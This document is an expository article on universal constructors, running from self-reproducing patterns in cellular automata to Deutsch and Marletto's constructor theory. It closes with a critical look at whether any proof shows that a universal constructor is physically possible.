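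Having a predecessor is not enough to make a pattern buildable. Salo and Törmä also proved that for every number *n* there is a pattern that could have a history of *n* steps but not of *n* + 1. Such a pattern can appear no later than step *n*. In *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life*, Salo and Törmä (2023) showed that no program can decide, for every repeating pattern that fills the grid, whether it has even one predecessor. For finite patterns, a program can decide this by trying every possibility, but a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

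### Can everything that computes also reproduce?

A universal constructor can build a universal computer, but a world with universal computers need not have self-reproducing machines. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) presents a cellular automaton that can run any computation but in which nothing reproduces. It would be natural to guess otherwise, because every general programming language allows quines, programs that print their own text.

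They first had to define what it means for a grid of cells to compute. With a complicated enough code for writing in the question and reading out the answer, almost any process could pass for a computer, because the code would do the computing. Cotler and colleagues therefore limit how much work the code may do, and they distinguish two kinds of universality:

- An automaton is *locally universal* if it can run any Turing machine inside a finite region, which may grow as the machine uses more tape.
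- An automaton is *globally universal* if it can imitate the entire grid of any other cellular automaton of the same or lower dimension, with neighbouring regions represented by neighbouring blocks of cells.

The counterexample, the "non-talking heads" automaton, is a single row of cells. Each cell holds a tape symbol and may also hold an arrow and a head, which acts as a Turing machine. A head reads the symbol, writes a new one, leaves an arrow pointing in the direction it will move, and then moves. A lone head on an unmarked row can carry out any computation, so the automaton is locally universal.

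The rule keeps heads from influencing each other. Heads halt when they become adjacent. A head also halts if it is about to enter a cell whose arrow points the way it is moving, because that arrow marks another head's territory. Its own trail never stops it, because the arrows it left all point towards it when it turns back. Cotler and colleagues prove that each head therefore always stays between the starting positions of its neighbouring heads.

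The rule never creates a head, either. A pattern with ten heads can never gain an eleventh, so it can produce only a limited number of working copies. The rule therefore fails even the weak test that Cotler and colleagues set for self-reproduction, which requires only a pattern that changes over at least two steps and whose copies increase without limit. Their proof also covers rows that start with heads at regular intervals along their whole length, since a disturbance can affect only the nearest heads.

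A head in this automaton can still run a quine and write out its own program repeatedly, but the copies are inert text with no head to read them. A head can write any string of symbols but cannot make another head, so the automaton has no universal constructor of machines. Cotler and colleagues compare this to an organism that can use its genes to make proteins but cannot reproduce.

They arrange the automata in a strict hierarchy, in which each class is contained in the next and is smaller than it:

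```
globally universal  ⊂  host to universal self-reproducers  ⊂  locally universal
```

A globally universal automaton, such as the Game of Life, can imitate von Neumann's grid and everything on it, including his self-reproducing machine. Some reversible automata can host a universal self-reproducer but cannot imitate an irreversible grid, so they belong to the middle class but not the first. The non-talking heads automaton belongs only to the last class.

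The firmest result is that universal computation does not guarantee self-reproduction. Cotler and colleagues acknowledge that the middle class has no complete definition. They list conditions that any acceptable definition should meet, and the place of the globally universal automata in the hierarchy depends partly on those conditions. Their counterexample, which separates computation from self-reproduction, is artificial because they designed its rule to keep the heads apart. The two may well go together under most rules not designed to separate them. Cotler and colleagues conjecture that Rule 110, a very simple one-dimensional automaton that can compute anything, allows universal self-reproducers, but nobody has proved it.

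### Loops, and patterns that the grid copies

Christopher Langton had argued that universal computation was sufficient for self-reproduction but not necessary. The non-talking heads automaton is a counterexample to the first claim, though his own loops, from 1984, show that he was right about the second. A Langton loop is a ring of cells with a short arm. Instructions circulate around the ring, and each one splits into two copies where the arm begins. One copy stays in the ring and the other travels to the tip of the arm, where it makes the arm grow or turn a corner. After enough turns the arm closes into a second ring, which already contains the instructions, and the two rings separate.

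The loop has 86 cells, each with eight possible states, compared with estimates of 50,000 to 200,000 cells for von Neumann's machine. It is so much smaller because it can build only another loop. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) points out that the loop also fails von Neumann's requirement that a self-reproducer be able to pass on mutations, because it can only make identical copies. Hiroki Sayama's "evoloops" of 1999 added this ability. When evoloops collide, their instructions change, and the variants that reproduce fastest take over the grid.

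Other researchers have reduced the loop to 12 cells and then to five. Sayama and Nehaniv doubt that the smallest versions still deserve to be called self-reproducers, because at that size the rule of the grid may be doing all the work. In the extreme case the object contributes nothing. Take a row in which each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise:

```
step 0    0 0 1 1 0 0
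step 1    0 1 1 1 1 0
step 2    1 1 0 0 1 1
```

After two steps there are two separate copies of the pair of 1s. Any finite pattern will multiply under this rule, even a random one.

*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) proposes telling the two apart by altering an object and seeing which alterations its offspring inherit. The offspring of von Neumann's machine inherit changes to the description but not damage to the builder. Doubrovinski uses this difference to define an object's "code" and its "machine". An object counts as a self-reproducer if it multiplies, if it has both parts, if the code contains the information needed to work out the machine, and if removing the machine stops the copying of the code.

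The pair of 1s fails the definition because it has no machine. Every change to it shows up in the copies, and no part of it is needed for the rest to multiply. Doubrovinski proves that the definition excludes all rules that copy every pattern, as well as the simple spreading of 1s that troubled Burks. He also shows, in an abstract model of reproduction, that observation alone is never enough to distinguish a machine that rebuilds itself from a description from one that its surroundings copy. The two can produce exactly the same sequence of events, so telling them apart requires interfering with the process.

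It is less certain that the definition includes what it should. Doubrovinski's proof that von Neumann's machine qualifies depends on several hypotheses about the machine that he states but does not prove. The paper is also only days old, so other researchers have had little time to look for counterexamples.

### From grids to physics

Some of these conclusions do not depend on the details of any grid. "Universal" refers to what some machine can build, which may be less than what can exist. A world that contains universal computers does not necessarily contain universal constructors. Self-reproduction does not imply universal construction either, since Langton's loops reproduce but cannot build anything else. The existence of computers and self-reproducing bacteria is therefore not evidence that physics allows a universal constructor.

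The theorems of Moore and Myhill are harder to apply to physics. They concern rules that lose information, whereas the basic laws of physics appear to be reversible, so that the complete state of a closed system determines its past as well as its future. The blog page *garden of eden states* quotes Moore comparing erasure in an automaton to wiping a blackboard. Erasure on his grid leaves no trace, but the chalk from a real blackboard ends up on the cloth and in the air, and in principle its arrangement still records what was written. If the laws of physics are reversible in this way, every physical state has a predecessor and there are no physical Gardens of Eden.

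Reversibility does not make everything buildable, however. If every cell on a grid keeps its state forever, the rule is reversible and every pattern has a predecessor, namely itself, but nothing can be built. Reversibility does not rule out construction either, since Cotler and colleagues prove that universal self-reproducers exist on some reversible grids in two or more dimensions. Whether a physical object could resemble Salo and Törmä's pattern therefore depends on the particular laws of physics, and their proof covers only the rule of Life.

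Physical machines also have to cope with noise, which is absent from all of these grids. In *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, Norton (2026) built a universal constructor from simple on-off units like the ones in von Neumann's early work. It can build any network that fits into its memory, including itself. Norton then let each unit give the wrong output at random with a small probability, and protected the machine by using many copies of every unit. If the units have at most ten inputs each, his results imply that enough copies will keep the machine reproducing as long as the error rate is below about 1.8%. Above 5%, some of its units fail almost every time, and adding copies makes this worse.

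## How does constructor theory turn the idea into a claim about physics?

Physicists usually explain an event by applying laws of motion to an earlier state of the system. Deutsch calls this the "prevailing conception" of physics. A universal constructor does not appear in these laws because it would be made of many particles, and the laws for those particles already determine everything it would do. The basic question in constructor theory is instead which transformations can be caused, which cannot, and why.

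Suppose an inventor asks why a perpetual motion machine doesn't work. One true answer is that an axle exerts too little torque on the wheel, but the inventor may then modify the axle. Another is that the machine would violate a conservation law, so no modification will help. Deutsch wants all the fundamental laws of physics to be like the conservation law, which rules out a transformation no matter what machine is used.

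### Ammonia and its catalyst

Chemists already think this way about catalysts. Industrial plants make ammonia by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over iron:

```
             iron
N2 + 3H2   -------->   2NH3
```

Chemists often leave the iron catalyst out of the equation, because most laws of chemistry hold for any catalyst. For example, the atoms must balance, and the gases must combine in whole-number ratios.

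Deutsch objects to treating the iron as just another ingredient, with the same quantity on both sides of the arrow. The laws of chemistry fix the ratio of hydrogen to nitrogen at three to one, but not the ratio of iron to nitrogen. Each iron atom can catalyse the reaction repeatedly, so the amount needed depends on such things as the size of the container. He therefore thinks chemists are right to treat catalysts differently from ingredients, and he proposes that physicists do the same with all constructors.

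Deutsch compares a catalyst to a car factory to answer the objection that a catalyst does not cause a reaction but only speeds up one that would happen anyway. Random motion would eventually assemble the parts of a car too, but so slowly that they would rust first. The container is part of the constructor along with the iron, because in empty space the two gases would drift apart before they reacted.

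### Tasks as sets of pairs

Formally, a task is a set of ordered pairs, each linking a permitted input state to a permitted output state. The ammonia task has a single pair:

```
{ N2 + 3H2 → 2NH3 }
```

A full statement would add the energy the process takes in and the heat it gives off. Deutsch uses a more abstract example to show how to read a longer list:

```
{ p → q,   q → r,   q → s }
```

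A constructor for this task must produce *q* whenever it receives *p*. If it receives *q*, it may produce either *r* or *s*. Any other input falls outside the task. Adding an input therefore makes a task harder, and allowing another output for the same input makes it easier.

A task can permit several outputs for the same input, which matters when stating what cannot happen. One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen cannot make three or more molecules of ammonia, because there are not enough atoms. Deutsch expresses this as one task with the input N2 + 3H2 and the permitted outputs 3NH3, 4NH3, 5NH3 and so on. A machine that reliably produced any one of these outputs would perform the task, so calling the task impossible rules them all out.

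A task can specify its substrates only by their properties, not by their names or locations. Turning the Eiffel Tower into a billion toy models of itself is therefore not a task, but turning any structure with the same specification into those models is. Similarly, the ammonia task applies to any nitrogen of the right kind.

Later papers in constructor theory replace exact states with attributes, which are sets of states that share a property, such as all the arrangements of molecules that count as a tank of ammonia at a certain temperature. Gogioso, Waseem and colleagues (2024), in *Constructor Theory as Process Theory*, translated the state and attribute versions into the mathematics of composable processes and proved that neither can express more than the other.

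### What "possible" requires

A task is possible only if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately or repeatably it can be performed.

A simple iron reactor does badly on both counts, because the reaction stops at an equilibrium with some of the gas unused and the iron slowly loses its activity. A better plant can remove the ammonia, recycle the unused gas and protect the iron. The task would be impossible only if some law limited how far such improvements could go. In *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015), Marletto therefore treats a perfect constructor as shorthand for an endless sequence of possible machines that perform the task approximately.

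The repeatability requirement disqualified the door-pressing robot with its own battery. An ammonia plant that powered its compressors from a built-in fuel tank would fail for the same reason, so the fuel has to count as one of its inputs. Deutsch's general rule is to judge a constructor by what it would do if it and its substrates were isolated from everything else. This also keeps a machine with an external power supply from counting as a perpetual motion machine.

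Gogioso and colleagues give the repeatability condition a compact form. Let C be the constructor and let P be the set of states in which it works. Then every run must have this pattern:

```
[input state,  C in P]   →   [output state,  C in P]
```

C may change during the run as long as it stays in P. For instance, the atoms on the iron's surface can shift, provided the iron still works. This definition covers only perfect constructors and omits Deutsch's sequence of better and better approximations.

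A task can be possible even if nobody knows how to perform it or has the resources to. Deutsch argues that if an obstacle would remain no matter what anyone knew, a statement of that fact would be a law of nature, and the task would be impossible. Every other obstacle is a temporary lack of knowledge or resources. The theory therefore has no middle category for tasks that no law forbids but that nobody will ever be able to perform.

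### Combining tasks

Constructor theory combines tasks in two basic ways. In serial composition, one task works on the output of another. For example, one task splits water to produce hydrogen, and the next uses the hydrogen to make ammonia. In parallel composition, each task transforms its own substrate. Using both kinds of composition gives networks of tasks. A network is "regular" if the permitted outputs of each task are permitted inputs of the next.

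Deutsch conjectures, as a law of physics, that every regular network of possible tasks is itself a possible task. He calls this the composition principle. A universal constructor depends heavily on something like it, because a machine that builds tools to build other tools performs a long network of tasks. The principle restricts other theories. According to Marletto and colleagues, it rules out laws of motion that limit how deeply computers can nest one computation inside another. It also requires the early universe to have provided raw materials that could be assembled into constructors.

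Gogioso and colleagues prove a version of the principle. If C performs one task and D performs another, C and D side by side make a constructor for the combination. Their proof assumes perfect constructors and a fresh one for each task, and they note that the proof becomes more complicated if one machine has to do both tasks. Real machines may finish at different times, and they make errors that can build up along a chain. Deutsch thinks that when two particular machines cannot work together, some other arrangement will achieve the same result. He accepts that the principle, as he states it, may be only approximately true.

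A possible task can even consist of two impossible ones. Suppose one vessel holds N2 + 3H2 and another holds 3NH3. Consider these tasks:

```
vessel 1:   N2 + 3H2  →  3NH3          impossible alone (creates atoms)
vessel 2:   3NH3  →  N2 + 3H2          impossible alone (destroys atoms)
```

The parallel composition of the two tasks is possible because swapping the contents of the vessels achieves it. Composing tasks means achieving their combined effect, which need not involve performing either task separately. Deutsch gives the general case of two tasks that each violate a conservation law, by equal and opposite amounts. He notes that this distinguishes constructor theory from the theory of computation, which deals only with combinations of possible steps.

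### Set-up cost and the universal constructor

A programmable constructor may have to build its tools first, so Deutsch defines its repertoire "up to a constant amount of naturally-occurring resources". He writes this amount as *c*(P, A) for a constructor P and a task A. It is the same for every permitted input.

If P has to build an ammonia plant before it can make any ammonia, the cost of *n* batches is roughly

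```
c(P, A)  +  n × (cost of one batch in a purpose-built plant)
```

There is good reason to ignore the first term, for set-up, because no machine could be universal if it counted. A universal machine must match every specialised machine, but an existing ammonia plant will always need fewer resources to produce its first batch than a machine that must build the plant first.

Deutsch sorts the tasks of a universal constructor into levels by how many layers of machines it must build first. He conjectures that some fixed number of levels is enough for every universal constructor.

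Deutsch's definition of a universal constructor does not limit the size of *c*. A machine could count as universal even if setting up for one of its tasks used more iron than the Earth contains. This is reasonable for a definition of what a machine can do in principle, but it makes universality a poor guide to what the machine could do with limited matter.

Under this definition, to claim that a universal constructor can exist is to claim that the laws of physics allow a machine whose repertoire includes those of all the others. Deutsch finds this plausible and conjectures that a proof will follow from the principles of constructor theory. Marletto and colleagues add that if such a machine is possible, studying its repertoire amounts to studying all of physics.

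### Pharaonic tasks

Performing a task does not include making the constructor or finding the materials. Deutsch calls a version that includes these steps "pharaonic", after the biblical pharaoh who ordered the Israelites to find their own materials for making bricks. The ordinary ammonia task starts with nitrogen, hydrogen, energy and a working plant. Its pharaonic version might start with air, water and rock, and would include mining iron ore, smelting it and building the plant.

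Deutsch counts a task as impossible if it requires a constructor that nobody could make from natural resources, even if that constructor could go on existing once it existed. Such a constructor would be like the stable pattern in the Game of Life that no machine can build. For a possible task, every chain of steps that leads to the constructor must begin with things that occur naturally.

But what occurs naturally varies from place to place. On an asteroid without nitrogen, the pharaonic ammonia task is impossible if it has to start from the asteroid's own matter. The ordinary task is still possible there, because its possibility depends only on the laws of nature. Under the newer definition of a universal constructor, the user supplies only a program. This effectively makes all the constructor's tasks pharaonic, so what it can do depends on where it is.

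Deutsch wants the facts about pharaonic tasks to follow from the facts about ordinary ones. This is ambitious, because the facts about pharaonic tasks depend on how the universe began. He suggests that principles requiring certain tasks to be possible, such as very long computations, might restrict the initial state of the universe enough to determine it. Nobody has yet derived the initial state in this way.

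### Information, thermodynamics and time

Deutsch and Marletto's theory of information, published in 2015, defines an information medium as a system with a set of attributes that can be copied and permuted in every way. Their interoperability principle states that two such media together also form an information medium, which implies that information can pass from any medium to any other with enough capacity. Quantum systems belong to a special class in which two sets of attributes can each be copied but their union cannot. Marletto's *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) restates the laws of thermodynamics without using probabilities. Its second law concerns tasks that mechanical means alone can perform in one direction but not in reverse. Stirring, for example, can warm water but cannot cool it. Deutsch had proposed in 2012 that a theory of time begin with clocks, treating a timer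 as a substrate that any other timer of the same duration could replace. He and Marletto developed a theory of clocks and time in 2025, which Marletto and colleagues cite for how the idea fits with existing laws of motion.

### Objections and replies

Deutsch argues that constructor theory does more than restate known physics, because principles can contain information that laws of motion lack. He anticipated that some readers would see the theory as "mere commentary on the laws of nature". The objection is that if the laws of motion already determine everything that happens, they also determine which tasks are possible, so a list of those tasks adds nothing. Deutsch's version of the conservation of energy shows what a principle can add. As usually stated, conservation of energy means that one system can gain only what another loses. This alone would allow a machine to give out energy forever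 while its own energy fell ever further below zero. To rule the machine out, physicists need the separate fact that energy has a minimum. Deutsch's version excludes it directly, because under that version any task that would change the total energy of its substrates is impossible.

The restated law is neater, but it predicts nothing new, since physicists already knew both facts. Constructor theory has a stronger reply where it proposes principles that nobody had treated as laws, such as interoperability and composition. These principles apply to theories that physicists have not yet found, and they could be false.

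A related complaint is that experiments can't refute a principle. In the 1920s, for example, some atomic nuclei seemed to lose more energy in radioactive decay than the products carried away. Wolfgang Pauli saved the conservation of energy by guessing that an unseen particle took the rest. Deutsch replies that any theory can escape a failed test by changing a background assumption, and that scientists should accept such a change only if it is a good explanation in its own right. Pauli's particle soon helped explain other observations. Physicists did abandon another principle, parity invariance, after later experiments on the same kind of decay.

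Other critics see a close resemblance to resource theories, which physicists use to work out what someone can make from a given stock of resources. In *A mathematical theory of resources* (2014), Bob Coecke, Tobias Fritz and Robert Spekkens define a catalyst as a resource *c* for which *a* cannot become *b*, but *a* and *c* together can become *b* and *c*. This closely resembles Deutsch's constructor. In *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* (2015), Fritz writes that his framework can express Deutsch's tasks straightforwardly. He considers it more unified to treat the constructor as another resource, alongside the input and output. Deutsch's argument about the iron in the ammonia equation supports keeping the constructor separate from them.

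Marletto replied in *Constructor Theory of Probability* that constructor theory has a different aim from resource theories, because its way of explaining things can be used to propose new laws of physics. The thesis *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025) likewise says that resource theories work out the consequences of existing laws of motion, while constructor theory has laws of its own. Marletto and colleagues add that a catalyst in a resource theory must return to exactly the same state, whereas a constructor only has to keep the relevant attribute.

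The mathematical resemblance is real, and no one denies it in these replies. According to the replies, the value of constructor theory depends on whether its new laws are true. Gogioso and colleagues, including Coecke, take a similar view of their own translation, warning that calling constructor theory "just" a class of process theories would be like calling prime numbers "just" integers.

The most technical objection is that two principles of constructor theory conflict. Besides composition, Deutsch assumes locality, the principle that if one substrate is in state *x* and another is in state *y*, the pair is in state (*x*, *y*). The usual form of quantum theory breaks this rule, because the separate states of two entangled particles do not fix their joint state. Deutsch relies instead on a formulation he and Patrick Hayden published in 2000, which describes each quantum bit, or qubit, by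 a set of matrices called a descriptor.

In the thesis *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026), Hamza Waseem considers a one-qubit circuit next to a two-qubit circuit, where the two do not interact. Separately, the circuits have descriptors made of 2-by-2 and 4-by-4 matrices. Together they form a three-qubit system whose descriptors need 8-by-8 matrices, so listing the original descriptors does not describe the whole system. Waseem concludes that constructor theorists must give up locality or composition, or find another formulation of quantum theory.

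The review by Marletto and colleagues, published a month later, does not discuss this argument. In *Constructor Theory of Probability*, Marletto had answered a different objection about non-locality, which concerned the fixed reference state that the formulation also uses. She argued that the description of a task need not include this state because it never changes. Waseem's example seems less damaging than he concludes. In his calculation, the larger matrices are the old ones combined with identity matrices for the added qubits, so a fixed rule converts one set into the other. Even if the conflict is real, it need not count against universal constructors, because Waseem's preferred alternative gives up locality and keeps composition.

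### Experimental tests

In their June 2026 review, Marletto and colleagues say that experimenters can test a principle in two ways: by testing theories that obey it, or by performing a task that it calls impossible. The tests they discuss are at very different stages:

| Test | What it concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entanglement through gravity | Locality and interoperability | Not yet performed, though a team has simulated it with qubits |
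| Photon experiment on wear and irreversibility | Whether one-way tasks are compatible with reversible laws | Performed |
| A single quantum probe driven by an unknown system | Whether the unknown system is non-classical | Proposed |
| Changes to the Born rule, which gives probabilities in quantum theory | The principles behind Marletto's derivation of the rule | Outline only |
| Organisms under heat, radiation or other stress | Whether lasting longer requires more knowledge in the genes | Outline only |
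| Programmable nanorobots or cells | Whether a threshold separates universal constructors from others | Speculative |

The gravity experiment is the most developed of the experiments not yet performed. Experimenters would put each of two tiny masses into a superposition of two positions and let them influence each other only through gravity. If the masses became entangled, gravity could not be classical, meaning it must have at least two properties that cannot both be measured precisely at the same time. The theorem behind this conclusion assumes locality and interoperability, so the experiment would test those principles indirectly.

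Entanglement between the masses would be a major result for physics but weak evidence for constructor theory. Existing approaches to quantum gravity predict it, and Sougato Bose and others have justified the same experiment with an argument from within quantum theory. Marletto and colleagues reply that their theorem needs fewer assumptions and so rules out more classical theories of gravity. If the masses did not become entangled, gravity might be classical, current theories might predict the effect wrongly, or one of the two principles might be false.

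None of the experiments so far tests whether a universal constructor can exist. Even strong support for interoperability would show only that information can pass between different kinds of matter, not that one machine can build whatever any other can. The review suggests using nanorobots or cells to look for a threshold between machines with a narrow range of tasks and machines that can extend their range indefinitely. It also suggests that a theory of universal constructors might predict new kinds of self-repair or construction, which experimenters could then try to produce. It gives no procedure for either test and no result that would count against the idea. Deutsch's paper on the theory, *The Universal Constructor*, was still in preparation when the review appeared.

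## Has anyone shown that a universal constructor is physically possible?

Nobody appears to have published a proof that the laws of physics allow a universal constructor. The case for one rests on a plausibility argument that Deutsch made in 2012 and on his conjecture that a proof exists. His planned paper, *The Universal Constructor*, had apparently not come out by early December 2026. In their June review, Marletto and colleagues introduce the theory of such machines with the words "Assuming that a universal constructor is allowed in our universe", and they write only that they expect a proof to exist. Vedral is less guarded in his blog post for lay readers, where he writes that constructors can by definition build anything the laws of physics do not prohibit, but this definition does not show that such a machine is possible.

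### The two-robot argument

Deutsch begins with whatever human engineers could build if given instructions. Someone could presumably translate those instructions into a program for a robot with humanlike hands. Let R be one such robot. Given the right program, R could build any other robot of this kind, so its repertoire would include every task humans can achieve.

If R is not universal, then some possible task, A, is beyond human reach. Performing A would presumably take knowledge that some other naturally occurring beings could create. By the same reasoning as before, those beings could build a programmable robot, R′, that performs A. Combining R and R′ with a device that sends each job to the right robot would give one machine that can perform every task either robot can. Deutsch finds it implausible that a law of nature could forbid those beings and us from cooperating in this way.

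The opening step, from engineers to robots, has independent support from Janzing (2018), who reasons in nearly the same way in *Simple negative result for physically universal controllers with macroscopic interface*. He argues that if people can control any physical system by acting on suitable devices, then it should be possible to build a machine that replaces them, with robotic parts for their hands and a computer for their decisions and timing.

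This step may not give enough precision, because possible tasks can be performed to any accuracy short of perfection and a robot with humanlike hands is clumsy. But tools can be more precise than the tools that made them. Janzing traces a line from the stone handaxe through the hammer and the lathe to the ion trap, which holds single charged atoms in place. This history shows that precision can grow a great deal from one generation of tools to the next. It does not show whether precision can grow without limit, which a universal constructor needs for every task that has no accuracy limit of its own.

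Engineers also improvise when a part jams or a material turns out to be impure, whereas a robot needs a program that already covers such cases. This worry is less serious, because the argument only requires that a good enough program could exist.

The step involving other beings looks like the weakest, since a task might be possible even if no natural being ever finds out how to perform it. On Deutsch's account, no law can forbid the knowledge that a possible task requires, but it does not follow that anyone in nature could create that knowledge. The argument does not need the other beings, however. By definition, a programmable constructor fails to be universal only if some other possible programmable constructor can do something it can't. If R falls short in this way, one can join that other constructor to it, whoever designed the other constructor.

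### Does joining the robots assume the composition principle?

The two-robot argument depends on something close to the composition principle, Deutsch's conjecture that any combination of possible tasks is itself a possible task, although the principle does not appear in it. The combined machine has to route each job to one robot, keep the other idle and leave both in working order. This could fail if R needs a vacuum while R′ needs a hot, dense gas, or if R′ gives off radiation that ruins R. Distance or a thick wall would solve most such problems.

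If R and R′ still could not work together, Deutsch would rely on the principle to guarantee some other arrangement. For machines that finish at different times, he even suggests moving the substrates fast enough for relativistic time dilation to resynchronize them.

The two-robot argument also relies on the composition principle where R builds tools that build other tools. Those steps are no more certain than the principle, which may hold only approximately.

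### From two machines to an unlimited list

Even if every step so far is correct, the argument does not reach its conclusion. Write rep(P) for the repertoire of a machine P. Joining machines gives the upper statement below, but a universal constructor requires the lower one:

```
for any P and P′, some Q has    rep(Q) ⊇ rep(P) ∪ rep(P′)
some U has, for every P,        rep(U) ⊇ rep(P)
```

The symbol ⊇ means "includes all of", and ∪ joins two sets into one. The upper statement does not imply the lower one. Similarly, for any two whole numbers there is a whole number larger than both, but there is no largest whole number.

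An imaginary world makes the gap concrete. Its only programmable machines are these, and the list goes on forever:

```
M1    job 1
M2    jobs 1, 2
M3    jobs 1, 2, 3
...
```

In this world, every job has a machine that can do it, and for any two machines there is one that can do the jobs of both. For example, M5 can do everything that M3 and M5 do. But each machine can do jobs only up to some number, so none can do them all. Repeating the two-robot argument leads from M1 to M2 to M3 and so on, without ever reaching a universal machine. Joining all the machines would take an infinite amount of matter.

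No machine in this world can build a better one. If M1 could build M2, M2 could build M3 and so on, then M1 would be universal, because with a long enough program it could do any job on the list by first building the machines needed. Deutsch's definition of a repertoire allows for this set-up. The missing premise is therefore that some finite collection of machines can build, directly or through other machines, everything needed for every possible task.

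Computers meet the corresponding condition easily. A universal Turing machine can simulate an unlimited number of other machines because each is a finite table of rules in the same notation. Von Neumann's constructor benefits similarly because every pattern on its grid is made of cells with the same 29 possible states. The obvious counterpart in physics would be a finite set of basic operations that could make any constructor.

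Marletto and colleagues seem to reject this approach. They write that universal constructors, unlike their analogues in computation and life, are not made from elementary building blocks comparable to bits or replicators. If they are right, a proof can't simply copy the one for computers, and they do not explain what would replace that proof.

### Levels of construction

Deutsch's conjecture that some fixed number of levels is enough for every universal constructor bears on this gap. For a robot that has to produce a car door, the levels might look like this:

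```
level 0    robot → door
level 1    robot → press → door
level 2    robot → machine tools → press → door
```

A limit of this kind could supply the missing premise. If one finite workshop could reach every possible constructor within five levels, the unlimited variety of machines would come from an unlimited variety of programs, and nobody would have to join infinitely many workshops.

The conjecture as it stands does not do this, because it describes universal constructors and so assumes they exist. A limit on levels would not be enough either, without a limit on the number of starting machines. In the imaginary world, every machine does all its jobs at level 0, so no chain of construction is long, but there is still no universal machine. If finitely many starting machines led to all the others, joining them would complete the argument, however many levels it took.

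However, limiting the number of levels would help with accuracy. If each level works properly 99% of the time and nothing corrects the failures, a chain of five levels succeeds about 95% of the time and a chain of 500 less than 1% of the time. Real machines could do better than these figures by testing their products and discarding the bad ones. But without a fixed maximum, a proof would have to show that such correction works for any number of levels.

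### Why there is no purely classical version

A universal classical computer can run the programs of every other classical computer, but no program can turn it into a quantum computer. Deutsch states that there is no corresponding universal classical constructor, a point he credits to the physicist Simon Benjamin.

Any constructor that can do everything classical can also perform quantum tasks, because it can build quantum computers. This follows from how much universal constructors can do and is not an argument against them. Consider a robot with no quantum processor that can assemble any ordinary apparatus. An ion-trap quantum computer is an assembly of electrodes, lasers and vacuum equipment, so the robot could build one and pass jobs to it. A constructor's repertoire includes what it can do through the machines it builds, so the robot's repertoire would include quantum tasks. If the robot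 were barred from building the quantum computer, it could no longer assemble every apparatus made of ordinary parts.

Deutsch gives this point only two sentences, and says that classical robots could "presumably" build a universal quantum constructor if one is possible. Even if he is right, a mathematician could not start by proving an easier theorem about classical constructors and add quantum theory later, because that theorem would be about a machine that does not exist.

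### How small could one be?

If any universal constructor is possible, there must be a smallest one, because every machine contains a whole number of atoms. In 2012, Deutsch left open whether it would be the size of molecules. He thought that a constructor that small might become central to nanotechnology, but that if the smallest were much larger, general-purpose nanotechnology would always depend on large machines for control and support. He also wondered whether the smallest one would be a curiosity, like the simplest Turing machine, or would rapidly become the most common pattern of matter in the universe.

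Marletto, Deutsch and colleagues now write that a universal constructor is "necessarily a macroscopic device". Their definition also requires it to supply and maintain itself, so they describe it as an open system, meaning that it exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. A computer is also an open system, but the theory of computation can leave out its power supply and repairs.

The change in definition since 2012 may explain part of the change in view, but a machine does not have to be large just because it must supply itself. Photosynthesising bacteria are microscopic and come close to supplying themselves. Deutsch remarks that the simplest machine for making a single Higgs particle from hydrogen may be an accelerator kilometres across, but a universal constructor could build that accelerator without being as large.

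The claim that every universal constructor is macroscopic is a strong one. It implies that no molecular machine could ever start from a program, gather what it needed, build a large universal constructor to carry out the rest of the program, and survive to do this again. Since set-up does not count, such a machine's own repertoire would include everything the large constructor could do, so it would be a microscopic universal constructor. The review gives no argument for the claim and refers readers to Deutsch's unpublished paper.

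Marletto and colleagues hope to prove that non-universal constructors can build a universal one under "no-design" laws, which are laws of physics that do not already contain the designs of complex things such as organisms. By the same reasoning, a programmable machine that could do this alone and pass programs on would already be universal. So the non-universal builders would have to be machines that do not take programs, or that each do only part of the work.

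### What a proof would have to show

Outside constructor theory, the physicist Sara Walker calls it "an open problem whether true universal constructors can in principle exist" (*Origins of Life*, 2017). Her definition is less demanding than the 2026 review's, since her machine only has to build every object in a given class and receives all the resources it needs. She regards living cells as approximations to such a machine and technological civilisation as a better one, because people make things that seem impossible without technology, such as satellites and the element technetium. These approximations are evidence that a constructor can have a wide range, but they do not show that the range could be extended to everything.

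Deutsch explains why existing physics has not answered the question. Laws of motion can show that a task is impossible, but they can show that it is possible only after someone has designed a machine that performs it. For a universal constructor, that would mean designing one from real matter, as von Neumann and Burks did on the grid. The alternative is to derive its existence from a general principle.

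Deutsch proposes the principle that, for computers, the union of all possible repertoires is itself a possible repertoire. Applying the same principle to constructors would extend the argument from two machines to an unlimited list, but only by assuming what needs to be proved. This is presumably why he asks for a proof from independently supported principles. Composition is one such principle, but it only combines tasks that are already possible and does not provide a finite set of machines that leads to all the rest.

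A proof would also have to deal with accuracy and wear. Programs are finite strings of symbols, while physical states can vary continuously, so there are more conceivable transformations than programs. This doesn't rule out a universal constructor, because it only has to approximate each transformation to any desired accuracy, and longer programs can specify the result more closely. The constructor must also remain able to repeat the task, and it must be possible to build it from natural resources. Under the 2026 definition, the proof would have to cover its supply of power and materials too.

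### Toy worlds in which everything can be changed

Some of these requirements have been studied in cellular automata that are closer to physics than von Neumann's. Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, asked whether a world could have laws under which its own contents can bring about any change in any finite region. He called such laws physically universal. For each desired change *f*, there must be a way to arrange the surroundings so that the following happens for every possible starting pattern *x*:

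```
surroundings + x   →   (t steps)   →   altered surroundings + f(x)
```

Nothing from outside the world intervenes after the start. One part of the grid controls another, and a further part could have set up the controller, so the boundary between controller and controlled is arbitrary. Von Neumann's grid has some active patterns that no builder can produce, but here the surroundings must be able to produce every pattern in the region. Only reversible rules can meet this condition.

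Luke Schaeffer found a two-dimensional physically universal cellular automaton in 2014. In *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, Salo and Törmä (2015) found one for a single row of cells and compared physical universality to von Neumann's universal constructor. Under their rule, a machine can take apart any pattern it receives and replace it with the required one.

These results show that simple laws can allow any transformation of any finite region. They do not provide a universal constructor, because each transformation may need a different arrangement of the surroundings, and that arrangement need not be able to cause the transformation again. In Deutsch's terms, it could be like a stick of dynamite, which is used up, rather than a robot, which can repeat the task.

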